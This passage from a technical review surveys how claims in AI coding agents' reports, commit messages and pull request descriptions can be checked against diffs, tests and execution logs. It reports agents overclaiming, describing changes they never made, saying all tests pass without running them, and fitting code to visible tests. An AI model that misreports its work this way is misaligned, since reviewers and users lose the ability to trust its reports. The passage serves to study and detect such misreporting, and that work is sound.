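If the agent claims to have added retries but only added a log message, neither the removed code nor the added code relates to retries, so both values are 0 and the formula classifies the false claim as consistent. If the agent did add retries, the claim relates only to the added code, and the formula does not cover this case. The trained model does not follow the formula exactly, but nothing in its training was meant to teach it about claims that were false from the start.

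Detectors can fail badly on text that differs from their training data. C4RLLaMA is an LLM trained on the examples from Panthaplackel and colleagues. Xu and colleagues measured its precision at 0.83 on a sample of those examples, then ran it on 500 Java functions with their real documentation. It flagged all 500, with a precision of 0.08. DocPrism's precision fell only from 0.78 to 0.58. C4RLLaMA also flagged 335 of 400 comments in the Linux test. It had learned from old comments paired with new code, and those pairs had never appeared in a finished version of the project.

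None of these studies tested a detector on agents' work reports, which differ from comments more than Java comments differ from one another. DocPrism is probably the best starting point because it does not assume that the text was ever true. Its over-promises are close to overclaims about code, and its under-promises resemble the omissions that any short report must have. But it checks only the current code, so it would accept an agent's claim to have added retries that were already there. A checker for claims about changes should test the text against both the old and new code, and the text should be false of the old code.

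These methods are most likely to work on an agent's claims about a named function, parameter, option or return value. For example, "`send()` now accepts `max_retries`" can be rewritten as a comment on `send()` and checked against that function's code. The classifiers also did best on this kind of text. With the extra word information, Panthaplackel and colleagues' classifiers had an F1 of about 0.90 on comments about a single parameter, compared with about 0.70 on one-sentence summaries of a whole function.

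A summary in a work report is harder still to check because it may cover several functions at once. About a third of DocPrism's false alarms occurred because the LLM could not see the other functions that the code called. In one false alarm, a function printed "bug information" by calling `info()`, and the LLM flagged it because it could not tell what `info()` did. An agent like READU's can open the other file and read the called function. Tools such as METAMON and *CASCADE* (2026) use generated tests to compare documentation with behavior.

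Other claims are about something that the text of the code does not settle:

- "Every payment call now retries" needs a complete list of payment calls.
- "Checkout is twice as fast" needs measurements of both versions under the same conditions.
- "The fix is live" depends on which version the server is running. The code in the repository is the same either way.

### Documentation that the agent writes

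Coding agents also write comments and guides that people and other agents rely on after the session ends. *Mind the Gap* (2026), about a system that maintains documentation, describes the hardest errors as those that nobody happens to ask about. These can later lead an agent to give a wrong answer that no one challenges.

When one agent writes both the code and the documentation, both can contain the same mistake. Suppose the owner of the online shop wants discount codes to work through the end of their expiry date. The agent misunderstands, writes code that rejects them from that morning, and documents the rule as "codes stop working on their expiry date". Because the text accurately describes the code, every detector in this section could work perfectly and still miss the mistake.

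A mistake that appears in both the code and its documentation may leave no contradiction for a detector to find, and tests of detectors tend to leave out such mistakes. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a test of an LLM that audits a project's documentation. The researcher planted 20 errors, each of which contradicted another document, the folder structure or the project's history, so the LLM had something to compare it with.

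Counting documentation updates does not help either. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 29,669 pull requests by agents and treats a code change without any documentation change as a sign of drift. That measure would miss the error of the agent that documented the wrong expiry rule, because the agent did update the documentation.

To find a mistake shared by the code and the documentation, a reviewer needs a source that the agent did not write. READU's outside checks could catch some of these mistakes, for example if the code and the guide both rely on a feature that another company's software lacks. For the expiry rule, the only such source may be the owner's request.

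Automatic repair can even create this kind of agreement. CCISolver treats the code as correct and rewrites the comment. In the Hoppscotch case, such a repair would delete "plus one" from the documentation. If the missing addition was a bug, the project would lose the only written sign of it. Xu and colleagues therefore have DocPrism show both passages to a developer, who decides which to change.

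## Comparing change descriptions with the changes

Comparing commit messages and pull request descriptions with their diffs is the closest existing method to checking agents' claims, because these texts are already reports about a diff. The diff shows both the old and new lines, so a checker can check whether a change happened as well as whether the text fits the current code.

Researchers call a mismatch between a change and its description a message-code inconsistency. People cause these as well as agents, sometimes deliberately. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 attack on event-stream, a popular JavaScript library. The commit message described a routine update, but the diff added a dependency with hidden code that stole the keys to Bitcoin wallets, and nobody noticed for several months.

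### Commit messages made false on purpose

Zhang and colleagues wanted to test whether language models can detect such mismatches. They needed many commits with messages known to be false, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the messages of 50,000 real commits according to seven rules. One rule keeps the true description and adds a plausible change that the commit does not contain, which closely resembles an agent overstating what it did.

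Claude also wrote its own message for each diff as a check. The researchers kept an original message only if it meant the same as Claude's, and a false one only if Claude's message agreed with the original and disagreed with the false version. This left 32,160 accurate and 19,967 false messages. In a manual check of 700 false messages, 694 were false as intended. The filter probably made the test easier, since it removed commits that Claude and the original author had described differently.

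Six open-weight models then classified each message as consistent or inconsistent with its diff. The table shows the two best models and the worst.

| What the false message gets wrong | Number of messages | Caught by Kimi-K2 | Caught by gpt-oss-20B | Caught by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a change that nobody made | 4,140 | 94.3% | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Names the wrong component | 5,242 | 91.5% | 88.4% | 23.3% |
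| Names the wrong file | 189 | 91.0% | 90.5% | 31.8% |
| Omits significant changes | 176 | 84.7% | 81.3% | 26.1% |
| Gives the wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 6,856 | 82.3% | 75.4% | 26.2% |
| Names the wrong function | 381 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 18.1% |
| Gives the wrong purpose | 2,983 | 67.4% | 52.2% | 16.4% |
| All false messages | 19,967 | 85.1% | 79.9% | 22.1% |

On average, the six models caught 63.8 percent of the false messages. The paper's summary puts this figure at 85.95 percent, but its results by type show that 85.95 percent is the share of accurate messages that the models accepted. The summary appears to have swapped the two labels.

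The best two models caught about 95 percent of the invented additions. But these commits were small, averaging 36 changed lines and 85 characters of message, or about one sentence. An agent's pull request can have a page of text and thousands of changed lines, so the same models would probably miss more there.

Five of the six models were worst at catching messages that gave a false purpose for a change. In one commit to Apache Doris, a database, a developer had removed a debugging line that could cause a bug. The false message described the removal correctly but gave its purpose as "improved monitoring". Gpt-oss-20B accepted the message under every prompt the researchers tried, because nothing in the diff shows why the developer removed the line.

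Adding information to the prompt often made detection worse. Five of the six models caught fewer false messages when they also saw 20 lines of code around each change, and five caught fewer when they saw two solved examples. Asking Kimi-K2 to reason step by step raised its catch rate from 85.1 to 92.5 percent, but also raised the share of accurate messages it wrongly flagged from 17.3 to 22.4 percent. Gpt-oss-20B was more cautious, wrongly flagging 10.9 percent with the basic prompt. If only one message in twenty were false, about 28 percent of gpt-oss-20B's flags would be correct.

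### Messages that models got wrong by themselves

Models also write false messages without being told to. For *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (2025), Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam trained three small language models to write commit messages and code review comments from diffs, then inspected the output by hand. Between 14 and 22 percent of the commit messages and between 43 and 47 percent of the review comments contained a hallucination, meaning that they departed from the diff, the task or their own logic.

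One message reported a fix "for protocol version 3" when the new code applied only to versions below 3. A reader could easily miss the error because the message has the right feature and the right number. Liu and colleagues also marked 6 to 16 percent of the commit messages as unsure because checking them required knowledge of the project. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current coding agents.

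Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluJudge*, built a checker for review comments at Atlassian, a software company. They treat a comment as a set of claims c₁, c₂, … and define a function G for a diff D:

- G(c) = 1 if something in D directly and fully supports the claim c
- G(c) = 0 otherwise

A comment counts as hallucinated if G is 0 for any of its claims. For example, one comment warned of an attack through database queries, but the diff only changed how the program waits for a reply and contained no query.

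Three researchers checked 143 comments written by an AI reviewer and found that 32 (22 percent) were hallucinated. An LLM judge then scored each comment from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (unsupported or contradicted). The best prompt told the judge to look for evidence for and against each comment, match each claim to lines in the diff, and then decide. It gave an F1 of 0.85 with Gemini 3 and 0.76 with GPT-5.1. A simple prompt with Gemini 3 reached 0.82 for about one cent per comment.

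The researchers also report that the judge's verdicts align with developers' reactions, but this evidence is weak. Developers gave a thumbs-up to 67 to 72 percent of the comments the judge accepted, compared with 66 percent of all the comments they rated. A thumbs-up also measures whether a comment was useful, not whether it was true.

Checking claims one at a time would suit agents' work reports, which often mix true and false statements. But under the definition of G, the checker would have to flag "all tests pass" in every report, even the honest ones, because a diff never directly supports that claim.

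### A score for 23,247 pull requests

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, applied the idea to real descriptions by coding agents. They studied 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents from AIDev, a public collection. A program gave each one a similarity score from 0 to 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

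Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. File type measures whether the agent changed the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. Task type measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". The program flags a pull request if s is below 0.61.

In an invented pull request, an agent writes that it corrected the rounding of discounts and added tests, but the diff changes only the file that calculates discounts. The description is about the right length, so scope is 1. No test file changed, so file type is 0. The description reads like a bug fix, so task type is 1. The score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60, and the program flags the pull request.

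The false claim only narrowly fails. If the file type score gave half credit because the agent did change the code file, s would be 0.80 and the claim would pass. Three more invented cases, again with every part scored as 0 or 1, show what leads to a high score under the formula.

| Description and diff | Scope | File type | Task type | s | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims retries in the payment client, but the diff only adds a log message there | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | No |
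| Describes a large change accurately in one short line | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | No |
| The same, in words that do not fit the task label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |

The false claim about retries gets a perfect score because the formula doesn't measure what the code does. The last description is accurate but gets flagged. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss subtle mismatches and penalize short, accurate descriptions.

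To measure the program's accuracy, two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They counted only the misaligned ones as errors for the program to find. The program's precision was 0.742 and its recall was 0.548, which implies that 42 of the 600 were misaligned and that the program flagged 31, 23 of them correctly.

In the full collection, the program flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7 percent. This is not an estimate of how many descriptions are false. In the labeled sample, 19 of the 569 unflagged pull requests were misaligned. At that rate, the program would have missed about 760 in the full collection, and misaligned pull requests would make up about 4.6 percent of it. These estimates are rough because the researchers chose the sample to cover the full range of scores, so its mix of pull requests differs from the collection's.

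Both percentages are far below the 37 percent of reports with an overclaim that Yang and colleagues found in real sessions. They judged each claim separately and used the session's log. Gong and colleagues judged the description as a whole, counted partial mismatches as aligned, and had only the diff, which cannot show whether a claimed test run happened.

### Claimed changes that were not in the diff

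Gong and colleagues labeled another 374 pull requests that the program had flagged, for a total of 974. They sorted the 432 with a partial or complete mismatch into eight types. The most common type, at 45.4 percent, was "phantom changes", where the description claims changes the agent did not make. Descriptions that left out significant changes made up 22.0 percent, and placeholder or incomplete text made up 18.8 percent. The other five types made up the remaining 13.8 percent. Since many of these cases came from the program's flags, these shares partly reflect what the formula can detect.

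GitHub Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. The program flagged 8.7 percent of Copilot's pull requests, compared with 0.4 percent for Devin, the agent with the lowest rate. Phantom changes made up 74 percent of Copilot's mismatches.

Some of these may be abandoned drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for "[WIP]" (work in progress) and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opens a pull request that describes its plan and then stops, the description will claim changes the agent never made. The claims are still unsupported, but a reviewer who sees an empty diff is unlikely to believe them.

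Projects accepted 28.3 percent of the flagged pull requests and 80.0 percent of the others, but drafts also make this result, the study's best known, harder to interpret. An empty or half-finished pull request would fail with any description, so the gap isn't necessarily because reviewers noticed the bad descriptions and lost trust in the work. Projects accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62 percent for flagged pull requests and 82 percent for the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20.

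Gong and colleagues still found an association after adjusting for the agent, the task type and the size of the change. That rules out some explanations, but they did not adjust for whether the agent had finished the job or whether the code worked. An agent that misunderstands a task may well write both bad code and a bad description. The researchers say that their study does not establish causation.

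Other evidence also suggests that descriptions have a limited influence on acceptance. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers said they relied less on explanations when an AI had written the pull request. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that pull requests whose commit messages explained both what changed and why were accepted less often (45.6 percent) than those with poorer messages (58.0 percent). The better messages probably accompanied different kinds of work, since they surely did not cause the rejections.

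### Why text similarity misses false claims

Gong and colleagues also used an embedding model to compare each description with its diff. It did much worse than their simple formula, with an F1 of 0.150. It flagged about 398 of the 600 pull requests in the labeled sample, including 33 of the 42 that were misaligned. Only 8.3 percent of its flags were correct, barely better than the 7 percent expected from random flagging. Flagging every pull request would have given an F1 of 0.131.

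Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, and a false description of a change usually has the same topic as the code. "I added retries" can therefore match a file with no retry code, as in the earlier payment client example. An accurate one-line summary of a large diff may match less well because it leaves out most of the diff's content. Small edits that reverse a text's meaning also barely affect the score. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a similarity check that missed all 56 edits that broke an instruction's meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug".

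The same weakness appears in the commit messages that Liu and colleagues inspected. They used three embedding models to measure how similar each message was to its diff. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen hallucinated message was more similar to its diff than a randomly chosen accurate one 52 to 62 percent of the time. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what a detector that flags low similarity would require.

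In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (January 2026), Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 agent and 5,081 human pull requests, all of them merged. Using the embedding model CodeBERT, they found an average similarity between description and diff of 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. They conclude that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with the code.

CodeBERT gives high scores to almost everything, so 0.936 is not as high as it sounds. Its embeddings cluster in a small part of the space, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) describes how this gives even unrelated inputs a high cosine similarity. In *Isotropy Matters*, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024) tested whether CodeBERT could match comments to their own code without further training. On a measure that is 1 if the right code always ranks first and 0.5 if it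 always ranks second, CodeBERT scored between 0.000 and 0.011.

Ogenrwot and Businge could have checked for this by scoring descriptions against diffs from other pull requests. If those mismatched pairs had also scored around 0.93, the high average would not have been evidence of coherence. Their word-based measure, which doesn't have the crowding problem, gave averages of only 0.125 for agents and 0.101 for people.

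When they prepared the diffs, they also removed information needed to check claims by deleting the plus and minus signs that mark added and removed lines. Without those signs, a commit that adds a retry loop and a later commit that deletes the same loop become identical text. The description "Added retries to the payment client" would get the same similarity score for both commits, although it is true only of the first.

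Pham and Ghaleb (2026) conclude in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* that agents describe single commits well but are worse at summarizing a whole pull request. For single commits, they had a small model write a new message from each diff and measured how similar it was to the one the agent or person had written. The similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For whole pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages in the same pull request, and the median similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people.

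The two studies do not contradict each other, because they compared descriptions with different things. But an agent that repeats the same mistake in its description and its commit messages can get a high description score from Pham and Ghaleb's method. A person who explains the reasons for a change in the description and puts only the details in the commits could score lower. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

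### What a diff can settle

A language model that reads the description and the diff together can do much better than a similarity score, as the results for invented additions show. But its verdict is limited by the evidence in the diff, which contains better evidence for some claims than for others.

| Claim | What the diff can show |
|---|---|
| "I changed only the checkout page." | Whether this is true of the committed files, because the diff lists every one that changed |
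| "I added tests for expired codes." | That the claim is false, if no test changed, or that a test exists, though it may not test the right thing |
| "I fixed the timeout bug." | Whether there is a relevant change, but usually not whether it works |
| "All tests pass." | Nothing about the result, because a diff does not record test runs |

The first two kinds of claim are best suited to automatic checks, since a program can often compare them with the list of changed files. A reviewer still has to choose the right diff. If an agent reports adding a test but deleted it in the next commit, the first commit's diff supports the claim, but the diff of the whole pull request refutes it.

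It is harder to judge whether a test is relevant. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used an LLM judge to assess whether pull requests contained suitable evidence for their changes, such as integration tests for a changed interface. Two people who labeled 25 pull requests for comparison agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.154. The judge's ratings also seemed to depend on presentation. It rated agents' pull requests better than people's, but the gap shrank by 34 to 60 percent after the researchers accounted for size, linked issues and whether tests were included.

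Whether a fix works may depend on code outside the diff. In the earlier search limit case, the agent did raise the default, but the search page overrode it. A checker with only the description and the diff would have had good reason to accept the claim.

Comparing a change description with the diff cannot settle whether "all tests pass" is true. The same code can pass on one machine and fail on another, and the diff is identical whether or not the agent ran the tests. Even a diff that plainly breaks a test is only evidence that the claim is false. Someone has to run the tests or find a recorded result for that exact version of the code. The same is true of claims about deployments and other commands.

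## Judging whether the code does what was asked

An agent can edit the right file and describe the diff accurately but still leave the bug in place. A conformance judgment is about whether the code does what the user asked, not whether the report is accurate. But an outcome claim in the report, such as "checkout now rejects expired codes", is often a claim that the code meets a requirement, so the methods for judging conformance can also test it.

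### Splitting a requirement into parts

Requirements engineers developed an early version of this check for documents, called satisfaction assessment. It asks whether the design text linked to a requirement covers all of it. Holbrook, Hayes and Dekhtyar (2009), in *Toward Automating Requirements Satisfaction Assessment*, divide the process into three steps:

1. Split each requirement and its linked design text into phrases.
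2. Match each requirement phrase to design phrases that use similar words.
3. Have an analyst confirm or correct the matches.

One requirement for a NASA instrument is that if the same error occurs more than 250 times in a reporting period, the software must replace the error code with a sequence containing the original code and the number of repeats. In the sample assessment, "the original error code" matches "an error code" in the design, but "will be replaced" matches nothing, so an analyst knows to check whether the design includes the replacement. The match is weaker evidence than the missing match, because a design can mention an error code without handling it as required.

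On the NASA project, the better of two matching methods found 74 percent of the correct matches, but only about a quarter of the matches it proposed were correct. Turning matches into a verdict is also difficult. In a follow-up, *A study of methods for textual satisfaction assessment* (Holbrook, Hayes, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2013), the researchers had to ask analysts where to set the threshold, because other settings could label every requirement satisfied, or none of them.

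Splitting a sentence also loses meaning that depends on the whole sentence, such as which action the limit of 250 triggers. *Leveraging Transformer-based Language Models to Automate Requirements Satisfaction Assessment* (2023) reports that a language model scored, on average, more than twice as high as the phrase method across five datasets. However, these studies compared requirements with design documents, which show what someone planned to build, not what the code does.

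### Asking a language model for a verdict

An LLM can compare a requirement with the code itself. In two studies, Jin and Chen gave models a description of a short Python function and an implementation, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run the code. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of programming exercises, and QuixBugs, a set of algorithms with known bugs.

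The researchers used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third also asked the model to fix any code it rejected.

In the first study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), all the code was correct. GPT-4o accepted 52.4 percent of the HumanEval solutions when it gave only a verdict, 22.0 percent when it also had to explain, and 11.0 percent when it also had to offer a fix. But a judge that approved everything would have scored 100 percent. The second study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), therefore paired each correct function with a buggy one. These are its HumanEval results:

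| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, verdict only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

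The longest prompt made all five models accept less buggy code but reject more correct code, and the second effect was much larger. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 used this prompt to judge 100 functions, 20 of them faulty, then at the rates in the table it would reject nearly all the faulty ones and about 29 of the 80 correct ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong.

Jin and Chen think asking models for explanations and fixes leads them to assume something is wrong. They sorted 4,190 explanations models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48 percent, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14 percent, it added a requirement that the task did not contain.

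When models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations identified the type of bug in only 38 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. An agent that acts on a mistaken explanation might change the wrong thing.

The exact rates vary between studies. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48 percent of the correct HumanEval solutions in the first study and 26 percent in the second. Newer models would probably do better on exercises this small, but real requests are often vaguer and involve much more code.

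*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) describes LLM checks of a specification against the source code of CardDemo, a larger application. An expert judged 93 of 120 LLM verdicts correct for the initial specification and 109 of 120 for the revised one. The expert could see assessments prepared by an AI, which may have raised the expert's agreement with the verdicts.

Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that did not ask for a fix. The first told the model to list the requirement's obligations and check them one by one, much like satisfaction assessment. The second told it to describe the required behavior and the actual behavior separately, then compare them. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval solutions rose from 52.4 percent to 72.0 percent with the first prompt and 85.4 percent with the second. But on MBPP, the first prompt lowered acceptance from 63.7 to 48.3 percent.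 Jin and Chen tested these prompts only on correct code, so some of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to accept any code, including incorrect code.

### Testing the judge's fix

The proposed safeguard uses a model's fix as evidence about the original code. When the model rejects a function and rewrites it, a program runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o generates from the task description.

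| Original code | Model's fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Accept the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask again, up to twice |

On average, the five models rejected 16.3 percent of correct code on HumanEval, down from 54.8 percent, and 28.9 percent on MBPP, down from 69.0 percent. In most cases, they also accepted slightly more of the buggy code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, accepted 3.1 percent of the buggy code on HumanEval, up from 1.9 percent.

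This result is weaker than it looks because the safeguard uses tests that came with the exercises. Correct solutions should pass those tests, so anyone who has the tests could run them instead of using the judge. New requests to coding agents rarely come with such tests, and the study doesn't show how well the safeguard would work with only the generated tests.

### Judges that open files and run commands

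An LLM judging a whole program first has to find the relevant evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent that maps the project's files, finds and reads the ones relevant to a requirement, and then judges whether the code meets it. The agent can also retrieve relevant passages from a record of the developer agent's steps.

The researchers had three coding agents attempt 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Grading the results took three experts 86.5 hours, including the discussions to settle their disagreements. Before those discussions, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 percent of the requirements. The table shows the verdicts on OpenHands, one of the three agents.

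| Judge | Requirements judged as met | Agreement with the experts' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' consensus | 42.9% | – |
| Plain LLM, without the agent's record | 11.5% | 60.4% |
| Plain LLM, with the record | 43.2% | 70.8% |
| Agent judge, without the record | 42.6% | 90.4% |
| Agent judge, with the record | 43.4% | 90.2% |

Without the record, the plain LLM rejected most of the work that the experts had accepted. With the record, it accepted almost exactly as many requirements as the experts did, but still disagreed with them on 29 percent of the requirements. Its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections must have roughly canceled out. A judge can therefore give a believable overall pass rate and still be a poor check on any single claim.

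Most of the agent judge's improvement came from finding the right files. Its agreement rose from 65 percent with no search tools to 90 percent once it could map, read and locate files. Giving it a memory of its earlier verdicts made it worse, because one mistake could lead to others.

Later studies also support using judges that can investigate. *AJ-Bench* (2026) reports that such judges consistently outperformed plain LLM judges on 155 tasks involving search, data and graphical interfaces. Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*, trained a judge, PRDJudge, to check Python projects. On work by coding agents that were not in its training data, it gave the same score as people on 92.7 percent of the criteria, compared with 55.5 percent for the model it was built from.

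For each criterion, however, PRDJudge had a command to run and the expected output, so it did not have to work out what the requirement meant in practice. In another test, the coding agents could design their own interfaces, so PRDJudge had to adapt the commands. As a result, Fu and colleagues could no longer separate the coding agents' errors from the judge's. Most requests to a coding agent are more like this second test.

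### What passing tests show

Running tests involves less guesswork than reading code, but how strong the evidence is depends on where the tests came from. If a project's existing tests still pass, the agent has probably not broken the behavior they cover, but they may not test the new feature. Hidden tests, which benchmarks keep from the agent, are better evidence because they target the request and the agent cannot tailor its code to them.

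Even hidden tests can reject correct code or accept incorrect code. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub tasks that each pair a reported issue with tests from the pull request that resolved it. Two LLMs looked for test conditions that might reject a correct fix. Coding agents then wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them.

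In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55 percent), a test rejected a fix that at least one of the LLMs considered reasonable. One test relied on a private function and setting not mentioned in the issue. In another task, a small model failed all eight attempts, then passed seven of eight after the researchers added one sentence stating the missing requirement.

The tests also let faulty code through. Of 1,854 distinct fixes that passed, at least 26.1 percent were wrong. The researchers counted a fix as wrong only if both LLMs rejected it and a script showed that it broke behavior the official fix had preserved. One fix to pandas passed every test but ignored an option called `into`.

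LLMs made many of these judgments, and people did not always agree with them. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the fixes that had been judged wrong, without seeing the verdicts. One found 10 of them incorrect and the other found 12. The fixes also came from a small model, so the 26.1 percent figure may not apply to stronger agents.

### Comparing recorded behavior with documentation

A program can also generate tests by running the code on various inputs and recording the outputs as the expected results. These tests show what the code does, but the code will pass them even if that behavior is wrong. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) uses an LLM to compare the recorded behavior with the documentation.

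1. A tool called EvoSuite generates a test for a Java function. In one example, the function should extract the package name from a class name. Because of a bug, it returned "ine" for the input "line.separator" when it should have returned "line". The generated test therefore expects "ine".
2. An LLM reads the documentation and the test, but not the function's code. It labels the test correct, incorrect or undecidable.
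3. The LLM also labels an inverted test, which expects any result except "ine". If its judgments are consistent, it should give the opposite answer.
4. METAMON asks about each version five times and combines the answers into a score.

With n questions per version, the score is:

score = [(C₁ − I₁) + (I₂ − C₂)] / 2n

C and I are the numbers of "correct" and "incorrect" answers, with 1 for the original test and 2 for the inverted one. Suppose the LLM gives ten answers. It calls the original test correct once and incorrect three times, calls the inverted test correct four times, and answers "undecidable" twice. The score is [(1 − 3) + (0 − 4)] / 10 = −0.6, which suggests that the code contradicts its documentation.

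Lee and colleagues tried this on 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, half of which contained wrong outputs caused by bugs they had planted. When METAMON flagged every score of −0.1 or lower, its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.48. With a stricter limit of −0.4, precision rose to 0.93 but recall fell to 0.20. Without the inverted tests, even a very low score was no better than chance at identifying wrong outputs.

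If one in twenty outputs were wrong instead of half, only about 12 percent of the flags at the looser limit would be correct. The LLM was GPT-3.5, and a newer one would probably reason better. But most pairs scored exactly zero, partly because the documentation was often too vague to settle the answer, which a better model can't fix.

### Tests written by the same agent

METAMON could check an agent's work against the user's request instead of the documentation. This matters when the agent also wrote the documentation. In the earlier example, the shop owner wanted discount codes to work through the end of their expiry date, but the agent wrote code that rejects them from the morning of that date.

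If the agent also writes a test, it will probably check that a code fails on its expiry date. The test will pass because it contains the same misunderstanding as the implementation. It is useful for catching slips, since it shows that the implementation does what the agent intended, but it is very weak evidence that the agent built what the owner wanted.

A common check is whether a new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The agent's expiry test could meet this condition, since the old code accepted expired codes. In *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the judge therefore also compares the agent's tests with the official ones. If the agent's tests are poor, the judge revises them using the official tests before running them on the agent's code.

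Ordinary projects have no official tests for a new request. A second person or agent could write some from the request without seeing the code, though they might misread the request in the same way as the first agent. It also helps to hide these tests from the first agent. In *Building to the Test*, agents that could run the tests passed nearly all of them, often without building the whole library they had been asked for.

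### Which way judges err

The judges in Jin and Chen's studies mostly erred by rejecting good code, while Advani's tended to accept agents' confident reports of success. Jin and Chen's models were given only a requirement and some code, and the longer prompts invited criticism. Advani's judges were given a conversation in which the agent vouched for its own work. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison alone doesn't show why the judges erred in different directions. But within each study, changing only the prompt or the agent's wording changed verdicts.

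Whether missed faults or false alarms matter more depends on what happens after the verdict. For a change to a payment system, a reviewer may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real fault. But if an agent automatically acts on every rejection, false alarms can lead it to rewrite working code.

Judges should probably not see the agent's closing message when they assess the code, since they can read the request and inspect the work without it. A rejection is easier to check if the judge has to quote the part of the request the code violates and give an input it fails on, as Jin and Chen suggest. Someone can then run the code on that input. If the request doesn't settle what the output should be, only the user can decide whether the code is wrong.

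## Checking claims against the execution record

A reviewer can judge the finished code without reading the agent's report, but the code doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests before reporting that they passed. Traditional trace links don't show this either, because they connect requirements, designs, code and tests, which are all products of the work. The execution record adds a log of the work itself, which software projects rarely have for work done by people.

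### From a claim to a verdict

Researchers check logs in different ways, but their methods fit together into a five-step procedure:

1. Extract the claims by splitting the report into single checkable statements.
2. Sort them into action claims, outcome claims and claims that the agent left something alone.
3. Find the evidence. An action claim needs the action itself, and an outcome claim needs a run that tested the outcome.
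4. Check that the evidence has the same target, conditions and revision as the claim.
5. Return a verdict of supported, contradicted or undetermined.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two steps. For the third, they tried simple rules first. If a claim named a file or command, a program picked the first log entry that contained the name. For a claim such as "I did not modify the config", it checked that there was no such entry. Rules settled 45 percent of the claims, and an LLM judge handled almost all the others.

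Matching a claim to the first record entry that names the same file takes little compute, but it can pick the wrong entry. If an agent claims to have edited a file, that entry may only show the agent reading it. A checker that gives verdicts therefore also has to compare the action in the claim with the action in the entry.

Finding a command that tested an outcome takes judgment. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a command as a check only if the agent already has a candidate solution and the command tests something the task requires. Running tests, querying a service, and deliberately opening a finished file to inspect it all count. Exploring the code beforehand or writing that the result "looks correct" does not. A narrow check counts only for the property it tests.

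The fourth step matters because the log often contains real work that doesn't match the claim. Yang and colleagues describe cases of each kind:

- **Target:** A user wanted an AI model's card in the interface to show why the model had failed. The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported that the reason would appear on the card.
- **Conditions:** A database update had to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but the code skipped the indexes for tables whose keys already combined several columns.
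- **Revision:** In the "deployed and healthy" case, the health result belonged to an older commit than the fix.

A checker that looked only for an edit, a passing test or a healthy service would have accepted all three reports.

### Working through "All tests pass"

The procedure handles the earlier case, in which the agent reported "All tests pass" after only reading and searching files, as follows:

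| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract | "All tests pass." |
| Sort | This is an outcome claim, because it describes the state of the code. |
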